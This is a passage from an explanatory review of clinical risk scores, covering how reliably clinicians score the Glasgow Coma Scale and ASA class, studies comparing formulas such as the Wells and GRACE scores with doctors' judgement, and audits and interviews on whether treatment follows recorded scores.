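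Training seems to help more than experience does. In the review, most studies that examined training found a benefit, while the results for experience were contradictory. Years of service made no significant difference in Nanjing, and Walsh and colleagues found no effect of experience on agreement about feverish children.

Some disagreement arises because there is no agreed rule for scoring a response that cannot be tested. A patient with a breathing tube cannot speak, so the examiner cannot score speech. Reith and colleagues describe several ways of filling the gap, including giving 1 point and assuming that the response would be normal, which gives 5. Two doctors who see the same things could therefore give scores four points apart. Reith and colleagues prefer that examiners record the item as untestable, but examiners still need a number to calculate other scores that include the coma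 total.

Scores can also differ because the patient's condition changes between examinations. NEJM Clinician (2008) describes a study that compared 3,052 patients' scores before they reached hospital with their first scores in the emergency department. The journey took about 18 minutes on average, long enough for someone to wake up or deteriorate, so two different scores could both be right. In the study of feverish children, 16% received a drug to lower their temperature between the two examinations, so clinicians may have disagreed about some of them only because the drug had worked.

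### One point near a cut-off

Under a well-known rule, doctors should intubate a patient (put a breathing tube into the windpipe) when the coma total is 8 or below. A one-point error can therefore reverse the decision for a patient who scores 8 or 9, but not for one who scores 4 or 13.

The figures that Zhang and colleagues published allow a rough estimate of how often this would happen. The two totals differed in 34.7% of their patients, and neither group of nurses consistently scored higher. If one nurse gives an 8, the other should therefore give 9 or more about half of 34.7% of the time, or 17%. The same reasoning gives the other rows:

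| First nurse's total | Action under the rule | Chance that the second nurse's total reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Intubate | 1% |
| 7 | Intubate | 5% |
| 8 | Intubate | 17% |
| 9 | Do not intubate | 17% |
| 10 | Do not intubate | 5% |
| 11 | Do not intubate | 1% |

This assumes that errors are equally common all along the scale. They are probably more common around 8, where many patients have brain injuries, so the real figures may be worse. Using the 32% exact agreement that Gill and colleagues found, the same calculation gives a reversal for about one in three patients with a total of 8 or 9.

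A score is most able to change treatment for patients near a decision threshold, so a small scoring error also does the most harm to them. A study can still report an excellent kappa if most of its patients are far from the threshold. Researchers who want to know whether a rule is safe should therefore report how well clinicians agree on the action it requires for patients near the threshold.

A doctor therefore makes sensible allowance for error by considering the cause of the coma, and whether the patient is improving, before intubating at a total of 8. The total also doesn't show which responses the patient has lost. Reith and colleagues recommend reporting the three parts separately, and the *Frequently Asked Questions* on the scale's own website give similar advice: "Use the Scale, not the Score".

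### ASA physical status

Before an operation, an anaesthetist usually assigns the patient to one of the physical status classes of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA). Class I is a healthy patient, class II has mild systemic disease, class III has severe systemic disease, and class IV has severe disease that constantly threatens life. Class V is for patients close to death, and class VI is for brain-dead organ donors. ASA class only just qualifies as a standardized score, because the definitions contain no points or measurements and the anaesthetist assigns the class mostly by overall impression.

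In *Mind the gap* (El youzouri, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), surgeons and anaesthetists at a Frankfurt hospital classified the same 684 patients without seeing each other's ratings. Kappa between the two groups was 0.25. Surgeons put 31% of the patients in class III or above, while anaesthetists put 53%. Random error would not produce such a one-sided difference. The surgeons consistently rated patients as healthier, perhaps because they do not normally assign the class and had to work from a list of examples. Trainees also made 90% of the surgeons' ratings and 70% of the anaesthetists'. But even the anaesthetists reached a kappa of only 0.36 against a panel of senior doctors who classified the patients from their records.

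Agreement can be much better within one specialty. Knuf, Maani and Cummings (2018) reviewed patients' charts for *Clinical agreement in the American Society of Anesthesiologists physical status classification* and found a kappa of 0.86 between two anaesthesia assessments, one made on the day of surgery. The kappas between these assessments and the class assigned by internal medicine doctors were only 0.16 and 0.17. The 0.86 may overstate agreement between anaesthetists if the later assessor could read the earlier rating. In 2002, *The ASA Physical Status Classification* reported kappas of 0.21 to 0.4 in Hong Kong and noted that anaesthetists had been about as inconsistent twenty years before.

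The vague definitions seem to be a large part of the problem. In *Improving agreement of ASA physical status class*, Abouleish, Vinta and colleagues (2020) describe agreement as poor when raters have only the definitions, so they wrote examples for their own hospital to add to those the society had approved in 2014. A score built from a list, such as the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which adds up points for particular diseases, leaves less room for interpretation. In *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*, three people calculated the index for the same 200 patients, and the kappas between them were 0.81 to 0.87.

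### Is gestalt any more reliable?

Clinicians who reject a score as unreliable usually rely on their overall impression instead, which may be less reliable. *The interobserver reliability of pretest probability assessment* (Rodger, Maser and colleagues, 2005) provides the most direct comparison. Two doctors separately assessed each of 110 patients who might have a blood clot in the lung, and rated the probability as low, moderate or high from their overall impression. Agreement between the doctors, measured by kappa, was 0.33. It rose to 0.62 when the researchers applied an explicit scoring model to each doctor's recorded findings.

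Both methods used the same two examinations, so different findings cannot fully explain why gestalt did worse. The doctors must also have weighed the findings differently. The model applies fixed weights, which removes that source of disagreement, but it could not remove disagreement about the findings themselves. Kappas for the patient's history ranged from 0.60 to 0.95, but among the physical signs only heart rate reached 0.60.

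The advantage might be smaller on a busy ward, because the researchers applied the model themselves and so avoided the mistakes hurried doctors make when adding up points. Only one of the two doctors was a clot specialist, which may have widened the gap between their impressions. Even so, the study is good evidence that explicit rules make doctors more consistent when they start from similar information.

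In the study of feverish children, Walsh and colleagues found that clinicians were more consistent about children who did not look ill than about the rest. Clinicians' overall impressions, or gestalt, may therefore be a reasonable basis for reassuring parents, but they are a weaker one for identifying the sick child.

### Does unreliability explain disuse?

Clinicians widely use the Glasgow Coma Scale and ASA class despite their limited reliability, which suggests that unreliability is not why clinicians drop other scores. *Effects of a scoring aid on glasgow coma score assessment* describes the coma scale as universally used despite persistent doubts about its reliability, and as a component of several intensive care severity scores. Anaesthetists routinely record ASA class, and *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* reports that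 hospitals and researchers use it to compare groups of patients and, in some places, to set payments. GRACE, by contrast, consists mostly of measurements that anyone could copy correctly, yet the Brazilian coronary unit that required it sent patients to angiography with little regard to their scores.

Convenience seems to better explain why ASA class is popular. El youzouri and colleagues point out that assigning a class requires only a conversation and an examination. GRACE requires blood results and a calculator.

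This comparison covers only a few scores, and "used" means something different for each. An anaesthetist can record ASA class for every patient without basing any decision on it, so its wide use may not show that it affects treatment. The coma scale is the stronger counterexample, because hospitals use it in decisions about intubation, intensive care and calling the trauma team. Its continued use suggests that moderate reliability alone does not make clinicians abandon a score, though doubts about reliability could still discourage particular doctors or wards from using one.

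A better test would make a score more reliable and then check whether treatment followed it more closely. Researchers have done the first part. Nyakuni, Kinkuhaire and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-rater reliability of Glasgow Coma Scale at a Referral Care Facility*, gave 45 health workers in Uganda a scoring aid, and the simulator trial in *Effects of a scoring aid* randomly assigned doctors to score with or without one. Neither study set out to test whether better scoring changed treatment.

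If a score is unreliable, clinicians can also appear to ignore it when they are following it. In the first example of 100 patients, suppose that Doctor A's ratings go into the chart, but Doctor B treats every patient according to B's own ratings. An auditor would find that 10 of the 30 patients with a high recorded score went untreated, and that 10 of the 70 with a low recorded score received treatment, a documentation-decision gap of 20%. Auditors therefore need to know how reliable a score is before they treat a gap of that size as evidence that anyone ignored it.

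## Accuracy studies: does the score beat the clinician?

A clinician who relies on their own judgment instead of a score loses accuracy only if the score predicts better. Psychologists have compared formulas with human judges since the 1920s and have usually found the formulas at least as accurate. Medical researchers who compared diagnostic rules with doctors' judgment mostly found similar accuracy, though the rules were sometimes less accurate.

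### Formulas against expert judges

In the earliest comparison, from 1928, the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois. He listed 21 facts about each one, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, whereas the count gave a prediction for everyone.

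In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades. They had test results, school records, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. An equation used only an aptitude score and school grades, yet it predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did and men's grades better.

Paul Meehl found about 20 studies comparing clinicians with a formula for his 1954 book. He scored one for the clinicians, but later readers corrected its statistics, and with that correction the formula equalled or beat the clinicians in every study. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) made the same comparison across a much larger set of studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47% of studies, and clinicians did in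 6 to 16%.

In one count of 136 studies, Grove and Meehl found that 64 favoured the formula, 8 favoured the clinician and 64 showed roughly equal accuracy. A study counted as favouring one method only if that method's lead was at least about as large as 60% correct predictions against 50%. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had nothing obvious in common, so we can't tell from them where judgement might be the better choice. The clinicians' experience and training made little difference. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more, which should have helped them.

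In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) explains the pattern with statistical decision theory. His explanation applies when there are few possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, and we judge predictions by average accuracy. Suppose that 100 patients have identical records and 30 of them have a disease. A rule that predicts "no disease" for all of them is right 70 times. A clinician who knows the 30% figure but has only the same records might call 30 of them ill. The choice of which 30 would be random, so the clinician would be right about 58 times (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58). To beat the rule, the clinician needs to know something missing from the records, such as Meehl's broken leg.

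Grove and Meehl thought it fair to count draws in the formula's favour, because a formula usually costs less than an expert. That makes sense for a parole board that could stop paying psychiatrists. In a hospital, a doctor examines the patient anyway and the score is extra work, so a draw is a reason not to use it. By that standard, clinicians did not need the formula in the 72 of 136 studies where they matched or beat it.

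### Diagnostic rules

Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, looked only at medical diagnosis. They found 31 studies that tested 25 rules against doctors' judgement in the same patients. They compared the methods on the proportion of patients each would rule out as not having the disease, which should be high, and on how many of those patients actually had it, which should be low.

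In 36 of the 46 comparisons, the rule and the clinicians missed a similar proportion of diagnoses. In 9 of those 36, the rule also ruled out more patients, which is a gain because fewer people need further tests. The rule missed more diagnoses in 8 comparisons and fewer in 2. It did not both miss fewer diagnoses and rule out more patients in any comparison.

The results for the conditions with at least two studies were as follows. Each entry describes the rule relative to the clinicians.

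| Condition and rule | Comparisons | Missed diagnoses | Patients ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot in the lung (Wells score) | 9 | Similar in 8, more in 1 | More in 1, similar in 6, fewer in 2 |
| Clot in a deep vein (Wells score for veins) | 6 | Similar in 4, more in 2 | More in 3, similar in 3 |
| Bacterial sore throat (Centor and Walsh scores) | 3 | Similar in 3 | Similar in 3 |
| Ankle or foot fracture (Ottawa rules) | 3 | Similar in 3 | More in 1, fewer in 2 |
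| Appendicitis (Fenyo and Alvarado scores) | 2 | Similar in 1, more in 1 | Similar in 2 |

For the other eight conditions, which included pneumonia, malaria and influenza, a rule that did better on one measure often did worse on the other.

Sanders and colleagues think that most of these trade-offs reflect different thresholds. For example, one of the two comparisons in which the rule missed fewer diagnoses tested the PERC rule on 8,138 patients with a suspected clot in the lung. The rule, which rules out a clot only if the patient has none of eight warning signs, missed 4% of the clots but ruled out a clot in only 24% of patients. The researchers counted a doctor as ruling out a clot if the doctor put its probability below 15%. By that standard, the doctors missed 29% of the clots and ruled out a clot in 67% of patients. The rule was much more cautious, but not necessarily better at distinguishing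 patients with clots from those without.

Sanders and colleagues found a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects in 27 of the 31 studies, and the biases do not all favour the same side. Researchers who applied a rule afterwards may have known the diagnosis, which would make the rule look more accurate. In two of the ankle studies, doctors knew that their patients would or could have an X-ray anyway, so they could safely say that one was unnecessary. In a French randomised trial where emergency doctors' decisions determined who had an X-ray, they X-rayed 99.6% of patients when they used their own judgement and 79% when they used the Ottawa rules. Doctors' judgement may therefore look more efficient in an accuracy study than it is in practice.

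Schriger, Elder and Cooper surveyed articles published in *Annals of Emergency Medicine* from 1998 to 2015 to see how often researchers compared a decision aid with a doctor's unaided judgement. Their abstract, reproduced in JournalFeed's *Decision Aids Rarely Beat Clinical Judgment* (2017), reports that only 15 of 131 prospective studies of an aid did so. They added six comparisons published elsewhere, and the aid was superior in 2 of the 21. The aids included single blood tests and scans as well as scores, so the results are not about scores alone. Still, the survey suggests that researchers usually recommend a score without checking whether it improves on doctors' own judgement.

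### The Wells rule in Dutch general practice

In *Ruling Out Pulmonary Embolism in Primary Care*, Hendriksen, Lucassen and colleagues tested the Wells rule against the judgement of family doctors. The study covered 598 patients whose doctors suspected a clot in the lung. For each patient, the doctor estimated the probability of a clot from 0 to 100% and calculated the Wells score, which runs from 0 to 12.5. Every patient had a D-dimer test, a quick blood test that is usually positive when there is a clot, and then went to hospital for a definitive diagnosis. Over three months, 73 patients (12%) turned out to have a clot.

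The AUC is one way to compare the methods without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a method ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC was 0.77 for gestalt and 0.80 for the Wells rule, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The methods differed more once the researchers applied thresholds. The table shows what would have happened if the doctors had kept patients out of hospital only when the D-dimer test was negative and the estimate or score was low.

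| | Gestalt below 20% | Gestalt below 30% | Wells score of 4 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients not referred | 152 | 219 | 272 |
| Clots missed among them | 2 (1.3%) | 3 (1.4%) | 4 (1.5%) |
| Patients referred | 446 | 379 | 326 |

With the usual 20% threshold for gestalt, the Wells rule would have avoided 120 referrals and missed two more clots. Both methods missed too few clots to show that either is safer. Hendriksen and colleagues conclude that both are safe and that the Wells rule is more efficient.

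Much of the gap in efficiency comes from the referral threshold. The doctors overestimated the chance of a clot, with a typical estimate of 33% when only 12% of patients had one. If they had referred only patients they put at 30% or higher, the gap would have shrunk by more than half. Most of the safety came from the blood test. Without it, 5.0% of the patients ruled out by the Wells rule and 3.6% of those ruled out by gestalt would have had a clot.

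Doctors in the study recorded the gestalt estimate and the score on the same form, so one could have influenced the other. This probably made the two methods look more alike. About 16% of the gestalt estimates were also missing, and the researchers filled them in statistically.

Hospital doctors have done better against the same rule. *Diagnosis of Pulmonary Embolism* (Thomas, Weinberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 1,038 patients in which gestalt had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.71 for the Wells score and 0.66 for the revised Geneva score. Hospital doctors see more clots than family doctors, and they may already have a chest X-ray or a heart trace when they make their estimate. But the same paper also reports a meta-analysis of 52 studies that found little difference. Gestalt detected 85% of clots and correctly ruled out 51% of the patients without one, while the Wells score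 with a cut-off of 2 detected 84% and correctly ruled out 58%.

### Gestalt and the heart

Gestalt has a more mixed record with chest pain. *Utility of the History and Physical Examination* (Dezman, Mattu and Body, 2017) describes an American cohort of 840 emergency patients with chest pain or breathlessness, in which clinicians' gestalt had an AUC of only 0.64 for acute coronary syndrome. Only 23 patients had the syndrome, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.77. The researchers had also excluded patients with clearly abnormal ECGs and those whom the doctor wanted to admit, which left the clinicians with the hard cases. In a British cohort of 458 patients, the AUC was 0.76.

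A third study asked doctors to rate how typical each patient's pain was of a heart problem, in 912 patients whose ECGs were inconclusive. The ratings had an AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, hardly better than chance, and experienced doctors did no better than novices.

*Diagnostic values of chest pain history, ECG, troponin and clinical gestalt* (Mokhtari, Dryver and colleagues, 2015) found gestalt more useful at a Swedish hospital. Doctors there had "no suspicion" of acute coronary syndrome in 441 of 1,151 patients, and none of the 441 received that diagnosis within 30 days. With no cases among 441 patients, the true risk is probably below 0.7%. The doctors were much less accurate when they had "strong suspicion", since only 41% of those patients had the syndrome. They had usually seen the ECG and the first troponin result before making these judgments.

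A low AUC for gestalt does not by itself prove that a score would do better on the same patients. Sanders and colleagues include one direct comparison, in 1,114 patients assessed for acute coronary syndrome. Doctors judged 26% of them to have a risk of 2% or less, and 0.7% of that group had the syndrome. A computer-calculated score called ACI-TIPI put only 5% of patients in that category. None of them had the syndrome, but the group was too small to save much testing.

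The evidence that doctors do worse by ignoring GRACE comes from research on prognosis. *An examination of clinical intuition in risk assessment among acute coronary syndromes* (Chew, Juergens and colleagues, 2014) followed 1,542 patients at 58 hospitals in Australia, China, India and Russia. At least two doctors estimated each patient's risk, giving 4,230 estimates. The researchers counted an estimate as too low if it was lower than the one from GRACE.

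| Doctors' estimates against GRACE | Patients | Deaths within six months |
|---|---|---|
| No doctor underestimated | 967 | 10 (1.0%) |
| One doctor underestimated | 429 | 25 (5.8%) |
| All doctors underestimated | 146 | 13 (8.9%) |

Patients whose risk at least one doctor underestimated made up 37% of the total and 79% of the deaths. After statistical adjustment, their odds of dying were still six times those of the other patients (plausible range 2.3 to 15.5). They also received less of the treatment that guidelines recommend.

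GRACE therefore identified risk that these doctors had missed. But the comparison favors GRACE, because a doctor is much more likely to underestimate the risk of a patient whom GRACE puts at 10% than of one whom it puts at 0.5%. The underestimated group was bound to contain more patients with high GRACE scores, who die more often regardless of their doctors' estimates. The adjustment may not have removed all of this effect. A fairer test would compare the AUCs of GRACE and the doctors' estimates for the same deaths.

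### Why the two literatures disagree

One likely reason is that a diagnosis is already true when the doctor examines the patient, so a doctor who looks harder or asks another question can find evidence of it. A death in six months' time depends partly on events that nobody can observe yet, so extra information helps less. Doctors also learn quickly whether a scan showed a clot, but may never hear which of their heart patients died after going home. These differences can't be the whole explanation, because Grove and colleagues included studies of medical diagnosis and found that formulas did better whatever the task.

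Some of the medical rules also include the clinical judgement they are compared with. The Wells rule gives 3 points if the doctor thinks a clot is the most likely diagnosis, and the cut-off in the Dutch study was 4. Comparing gestalt with the Wells rule therefore partly compares gestalt with itself. The revised Geneva score has no such item, and it did worst of the three methods in the study of 1,038 patients.

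The doctors in these studies also usually had help. In 33 of the 46 comparisons that Sanders and colleagues collected, they filled in a structured form before giving their opinion, often one that included the rule's own items. In another five, they could see the score. A doctor who has just noted the patient's heart rate, recent surgery and swollen leg has most of the information the Wells rule uses. Matching the rule's accuracy under those conditions doesn't show that doctors would do as well without a form, and it suggests that filling in a score might improve a doctor's judgement even if nobody looks at the total. Meehl's clinicians also had the formula's inputs but were still less accurate than the formula, so access to the inputs can explain only part of the difference between his findings and these.

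Finally, the two groups of studies measured different things. The older studies mostly counted correct predictions or calculated correlations. In the Dutch study, the Wells rule classified 56% of patients correctly and gestalt only 37%. Yet a doctor who assumed that nobody had a clot would have been right about 88% of patients and missed all 73 clots. Average accuracy is a poor guide to which method a doctor should use when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other.

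So a doctor who relies on gestalt for a suspected clot probably loses little safety, but may send more patients for tests they don't need. A doctor who relies on it to judge the risk of death after a heart attack could lose more, though the evidence for this comes mainly from one registry.

### When health authorities withdrew a score

Mental health staff in England had long used scales and checklists to rate people who harm themselves as being at low, medium or high risk of suicide. In its guideline on self-harm, NICE (2022), which writes clinical guidelines for England, advised against using such tools to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who goes home.

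The following year, the NHS's *Letter to Education Providers and Members of Psychological Professions Workforce Stakeholder Group* (2023) supported this with a figure. The scales had a positive predictive value below 5%, meaning that fewer than 5 in 100 people rated as high risk went on to have the predicted outcome. The letter concluded that the scales are wrong more than 95% of the time.

That conclusion is unfair, because any prediction of a rare event has a low positive predictive value. Imagine 10,000 people who have harmed themselves, 50 of whom will die by suicide within a year. A scale that flags 80% of those 50 and 20% of everyone else would flag 40 people who die and 1,990 who do not. Its positive predictive value would be about 2%, even though it found most of the people who would die. GRACE would fail the same test. The 72-year-old woman in the earlier example had about a 3.4%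 chance of dying in hospital, and doctors still call her high risk because early angiography may be worthwhile at that level.

NHS England's 2025 guidance, *Staying safe from suicide*, relies instead on the finding that four in five people who die by suicide while in contact with mental health services were rated as low or no risk at their last contact. This doesn't prove the ratings were useless either. If 95% of patients had such a rating, the other 5% would account for a fifth of the deaths, and their risk would be nearly five times as high as everyone else's.

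The figure does show that a low rating is a bad reason to withhold care, and the threshold model leads to the same conclusion. Talking to someone about their safety and planning for a crisis does little harm and might save a life, so it is worth offering even when the risk is very low, and no rating should rule it out. NHS England adds that suicidal impulses can change within minutes, so a rating goes out of date much faster than a GRACE score.

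NICE had little research on which to base its decision. Its *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022) included only two studies, and neither compared using a scale with not using one. One compared assessments by emergency staff with those by mental health staff, and the other compared nurses with psychiatrists. The committee relied mostly on its own experience, and chose not to call for more research because it thought new evidence was unlikely to change practice. Seyedsalehi and Fazel, in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, criticise NICE for drawing strong conclusions from so little evidence.

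Staff kept using the ratings after 2022. NHS England attributes this partly to a belief that they reduce legal liability and standardise care, and it now calls the practice "unacceptable". Clinicians are supposed to write a formulation instead, which is an account, agreed with the patient, of what makes the patient more or less safe. A formulation is closer to a clinician's overall judgement than to a score, and NICE found no study that tested whether it prevents more self-harm or suicide than a scale does.

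## Chart audits and interviews: does treatment follow the recorded score?

GRACE identifies many heart patients whose risk doctors underestimate, and those patients tend to get less treatment. *Non-ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, a 2026 review, describes such risk scores as indispensable for guiding treatment. If practice matched that description, a hospital that calculated GRACE for everyone would send a larger share of its high-scoring patients than of its low-scoring patients for early angiography. Researchers can check this by comparing the scores in patients' charts with what the doctors did.

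### The GRACE score paradox

Carvalhal and colleagues made this comparison for 570 patients admitted between August 2007 and October 2014 to the Brazilian coronary unit that required a GRACE score for everyone. The cardiologists planned angiography from the start for 394 patients (69%), the invasive group. For the other 176, the selective group, they planned to use it only if it became necessary.

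The average GRACE score was 118 in the invasive group and 116 in the selective group, a difference that chance could easily produce. Doctors chose early angiography for 68% of low-risk patients, 77% of intermediate-risk patients and 73% of high-risk patients. Nearly half the patients were low-risk, so roughly 180 low-risk patients went straight to angiography, compared with about 100 high-risk patients. (The three percentages don't quite average out to 69%, so either one of the published figures is slightly off or some patients are missing from the comparison.)

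Carvalhal and colleagues call this the GRACE score paradox, because the score was very good at identifying the 29 patients who died in hospital. To find out what the doctors were responding to, the researchers looked for findings that were linked to the choice of strategy. Raised troponin multiplied the odds of early angiography by 2.5 and ST-segment deviation by 1.8. Each extra gram of haemoglobin per decilitre of blood multiplied them by 1.2, so anaemic patients were less likely to go. The researchers combined these three findings into a second score and compared it with GRACE:

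| AUC for predicting | GRACE | The three findings that predicted the doctors' choice |
|---|---|---|
| Early angiography | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Death in hospital | 0.87 | 0.64 |

GRACE therefore predicted the doctors' choices no better than chance. The findings that did predict their choices predicted death much less well.

Troponin and ST-segment deviation predicted the choice, but GRACE, which includes both, did not, mainly because it also counts age. Raised troponin adds 14 points and was found in 63% of the invasive group and 39% of the selective group, which should make the invasive group's average score about 3 points higher. ST-segment deviation adds 28 points and was also more common in the invasive group (24% against 14%), which should add about 3 more. But the invasive group was three years younger on average, which should take off about 5. That leaves a gap of about one point, close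 to the two points the researchers observed.

So the doctors did take account of the facts that make up GRACE, but they favoured angiography less for older patients, even though age raises the score. Carvalhal and colleagues suspect that doctors react to one striking finding instead of weighing all eight factors, and that they are too pessimistic about treating the elderly. They also suggest that low haemoglobin may have been a sign of frailty or other illness. That would fit the more charitable explanation, that many doctors overruled the score for the same reason and GRACE leaves that reason out. The study did not collect the doctors' reasons, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

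The study also covers only one unit, and Carvalhal and colleagues warn against assuming that other hospitals behave the same way. It recorded whether doctors planned early angiography, but not how quickly they carried it out. According to *Measuring hospital performance in the management of acute coronary syndromes*, a Dutch commentary from 2014, hospitals used the cut-off of 140 to select patients for angiography within 24 hours. If the doctors in the Brazilian study used the score mainly to decide which patients should have angiography first, the data would not show it.

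A more basic problem is that the patients at highest risk of death may not be the ones who benefit most from treatment. Suppose early angiography would prevent one in twenty deaths among 85-year-olds with a 10% risk of dying, and one in three among 55-year-olds with a 3% risk. Treating 100 of the older patients would save 0.5 lives, while treating 100 of the younger ones would save 1. These numbers are invented, but if the real ones were anything like them, doctors would be right to favour the younger patients despite their lower scores. The study is good evidence that a unit can calculate GRACE for every patient without treatment following the score, but much weaker evidence that the patients were worse off as a result.

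### A compulsory form and an optional score

Patients who spend days in a hospital bed can develop blood clots in the legs or lungs. Injections of blood thinners reduce that risk but can cause bleeding. A hospital in Baltimore required doctors to record whether each patient on its general medical wards had a low or high risk of a clot. Unlike doctors in the Brazilian unit, they did not have to calculate a score. The hospital offered the Padua score to help them, but most relied on their own judgement.

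The Padua score gives 3 points each for active cancer, a previous clot, reduced mobility and a known clotting disorder, and 1 or 2 points for factors such as age, obesity or recent surgery. A total of 4 or more means high risk, and guidelines recommend blood thinners for these patients unless they have a reason to avoid them. Patients who score below 4 should get either no preventive treatment or measures such as compression stockings. Chaudhary, Damluji and colleagues (2017), in *Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis*, calculated the score from the records of 437 patients admitted in early 2015 and compared it with the risk level the doctors had recorded.

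The doctors' recorded risk matched the Padua score for 55% of patients, which is little better than chance (kappa 0.12). The doctors recorded 65% of patients as high risk, while the Padua score classified 45% that way. The following table also shows how many patients received blood thinners. Its last two rows are calculated from the paper's totals.

| Risk the doctor recorded | Risk by Padua score | Patients | Received blood thinners |
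|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 98 | 66 (67%) |
| Low | High | 55 | 41 (75%) |
| High | Low | 142 | 116 (82%) |
| High | High | 142 | At most 133 (94%) |

Treatment followed the doctors' own ratings to some extent. Among patients with a low Padua score, 82% of those the doctor had rated high-risk received blood thinners, compared with 67% of those rated low-risk. But doctors also gave the drugs to 107 of the 153 patients they had recorded as low-risk. Of those 107, 66 also had a low Padua score. This gap between record and decision is clearer than the one in Brazil, because the doctors acted against their own recorded judgment rather than overruling a formula they distrusted.

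Payment rules may explain why the form existed. In 2014 Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, began to tie some payments to whether hospitals had documented clot prevention, without checking whether the treatment suited the patient. Chaudhary and colleagues recommend paying less attention to documentation and more to appropriate treatment, a complaint Power would have predicted. Fear of blame could explain the treatment itself, since a clot that a doctor failed to prevent is much more visible than a series of unnecessary injections. Chaudhary and colleagues counted 1,017 patient-days of inappropriate blood thinners in the period they studied, and estimated that the drugs alone cost about $78,000 a year.

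This may not all be overtreatment, because the Padua score is a poor standard for judging doctors. Chaudhary and colleagues cite a comparison in which scores of this type had AUCs of only 0.56 to 0.62. Some of the Padua score's inputs are also open to interpretation. Of the 55 patients whom the doctors called low-risk and the score called high-risk, 43 had reduced mobility, defined as an expected three days or more of bed rest. A doctor admitting a patient has to guess how long they will stay in bed, and a researcher reading the chart later may make a different guess. These problems don't help to explain why 66 patients received the drugs even though both the doctors and the score rated them low-risk.

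### What doctors say they use scores for

Interviews can suggest why treatment does not always match the score, although doctors may not know or admit what influences them. Engel, Heeren and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding factors that influence the use of risk scoring instruments*, interviewed 31 practitioners at 11 Dutch hospitals that had introduced GRACE or a similar heart score. Some used the score to help choose a treatment, mainly by identifying high-risk patients who needed treatment quickly. Others continued to rely on experience alone. Practitioners also described using scores to put a number on a risk they had already judged, to confirm their view, or to justify the treatment they had chosen.

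The Dutch doctors often departed from the guidelines for patients who were very old, immobile or cognitively impaired, or had severe heart failure. This indirectly supports the idea that the Brazilian doctors shared a reason for sparing older patients angiography.

Hospitals had adopted the scores partly under pressure from a national improvement programme, inspectors and insurers. Some departments followed the guidelines strictly, but others had introduced a score "for registration purposes solely". A few interviewees doubted that hospitals would continue scoring if the programme ended. Practitioners who felt forced to use a score were less likely to consider it when choosing treatment. Being forced may have made them resent the scores, or perhaps only doctors who already saw no value in scores felt forced. Engel and colleagues recruited through the cardiologists who had helped introduce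 the scores, so the doctors they interviewed may be more enthusiastic than doctors in general.

American cardiologists gave blunter reasons for disregarding a score. A program called ePRISM shows them a patient's risks, including the risk of bleeding, before they open a blocked artery with a balloon or stent. In an earlier study at nine hospitals, its use was associated with more precautions against bleeding and less bleeding, but some cardiologists largely disregarded it. TCTMD's *Egos and Experience* reports that Carole Decker and colleagues interviewed 27 of the cardiologists to find out why.

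Some said that the tool left out things they could see, such as the details of the angiogram. This is the broken-leg argument, which is a good one if the missing detail changes the patient's risk. Others objected to using risk estimates to withhold treatment from low-risk patients, because they wanted to do their best for everyone. If a precaution is cheap and safe, the threshold model would justify using it for every patient, and the score would be of little use. A third group saw no need for the tool, and one of them said, "I don't need [those] data to tell me what I already know." In an editorial on the study, Michael Rothberg and Kathryn Martinez replied that the ePRISM results did not support the belief that doctors estimate risk as well as a model does.

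Doctors outside hospitals also describe scores as a check on their own opinion. *From Calculation to Communication* (2024) reports interviews with 20 American physicians, who mentioned at least 20 different risk calculators between them. They generally used the results to improve or validate their judgement and to motivate patients. Trainees used more kinds of calculator than senior doctors, and used them more often.

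The French family doctors whom Pautrat and colleagues interviewed used scores to persuade patients, raise awkward subjects, and justify a decision when colleagues disagreed about a patient's condition. Most said they relied on clinical judgement for the decision itself, and the experienced ones seemed least inclined to use a score. There were exceptions, such as one doctor who said that scores helped in deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics for tonsillitis or chronic lung disease.

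"Confirming a view" could mean two different things. A doctor might calculate a score as a check and reconsider if the result is surprising. Most scores would then leave treatment unchanged, but the occasional surprising one would matter a lot. Or the doctor might cite the score when it supports a decision already made and explain it away when it doesn't, in which case it has no effect on treatment. A researcher can't tell these habits apart in an interview without asking what happened the last time the score differed from the doctor's judgment.

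Surveys give a better idea of how common each use is, and some are more favourable to scores. In *GPs’ familiarity with and use of cardiovascular clinical prediction rules*, Ban, Perera and Stevens (2020) asked 401 British family doctors why they used scores, and let them choose several reasons.

| Reason | Scores for the risk of heart disease | Scores for stroke and blood clots |
|---|---|---|
| To guide treatment | 91% | 69% |
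| To guide referral | 24% | 71% |
| To comply with guidelines or a payment scheme | 63% | 55% |
| To inform or educate patients | 55% | 34% |
| Because the software produces them automatically | 17% | 13% |

Doctors who use a score for compliance may therefore also use it to guide treatment. But these doctors were describing their own practice, and as volunteers they may have been unusually interested in scores. *Use of global coronary heart disease risk assessment in practice* (Shillinglaw, Viera and colleagues, 2012), an American survey, found a wider gap between scores and treatment. Most of the physicians who responded knew about heart-risk calculators but did not use them, and many of those who did calculate the risk did not use it to guide prescriptions.

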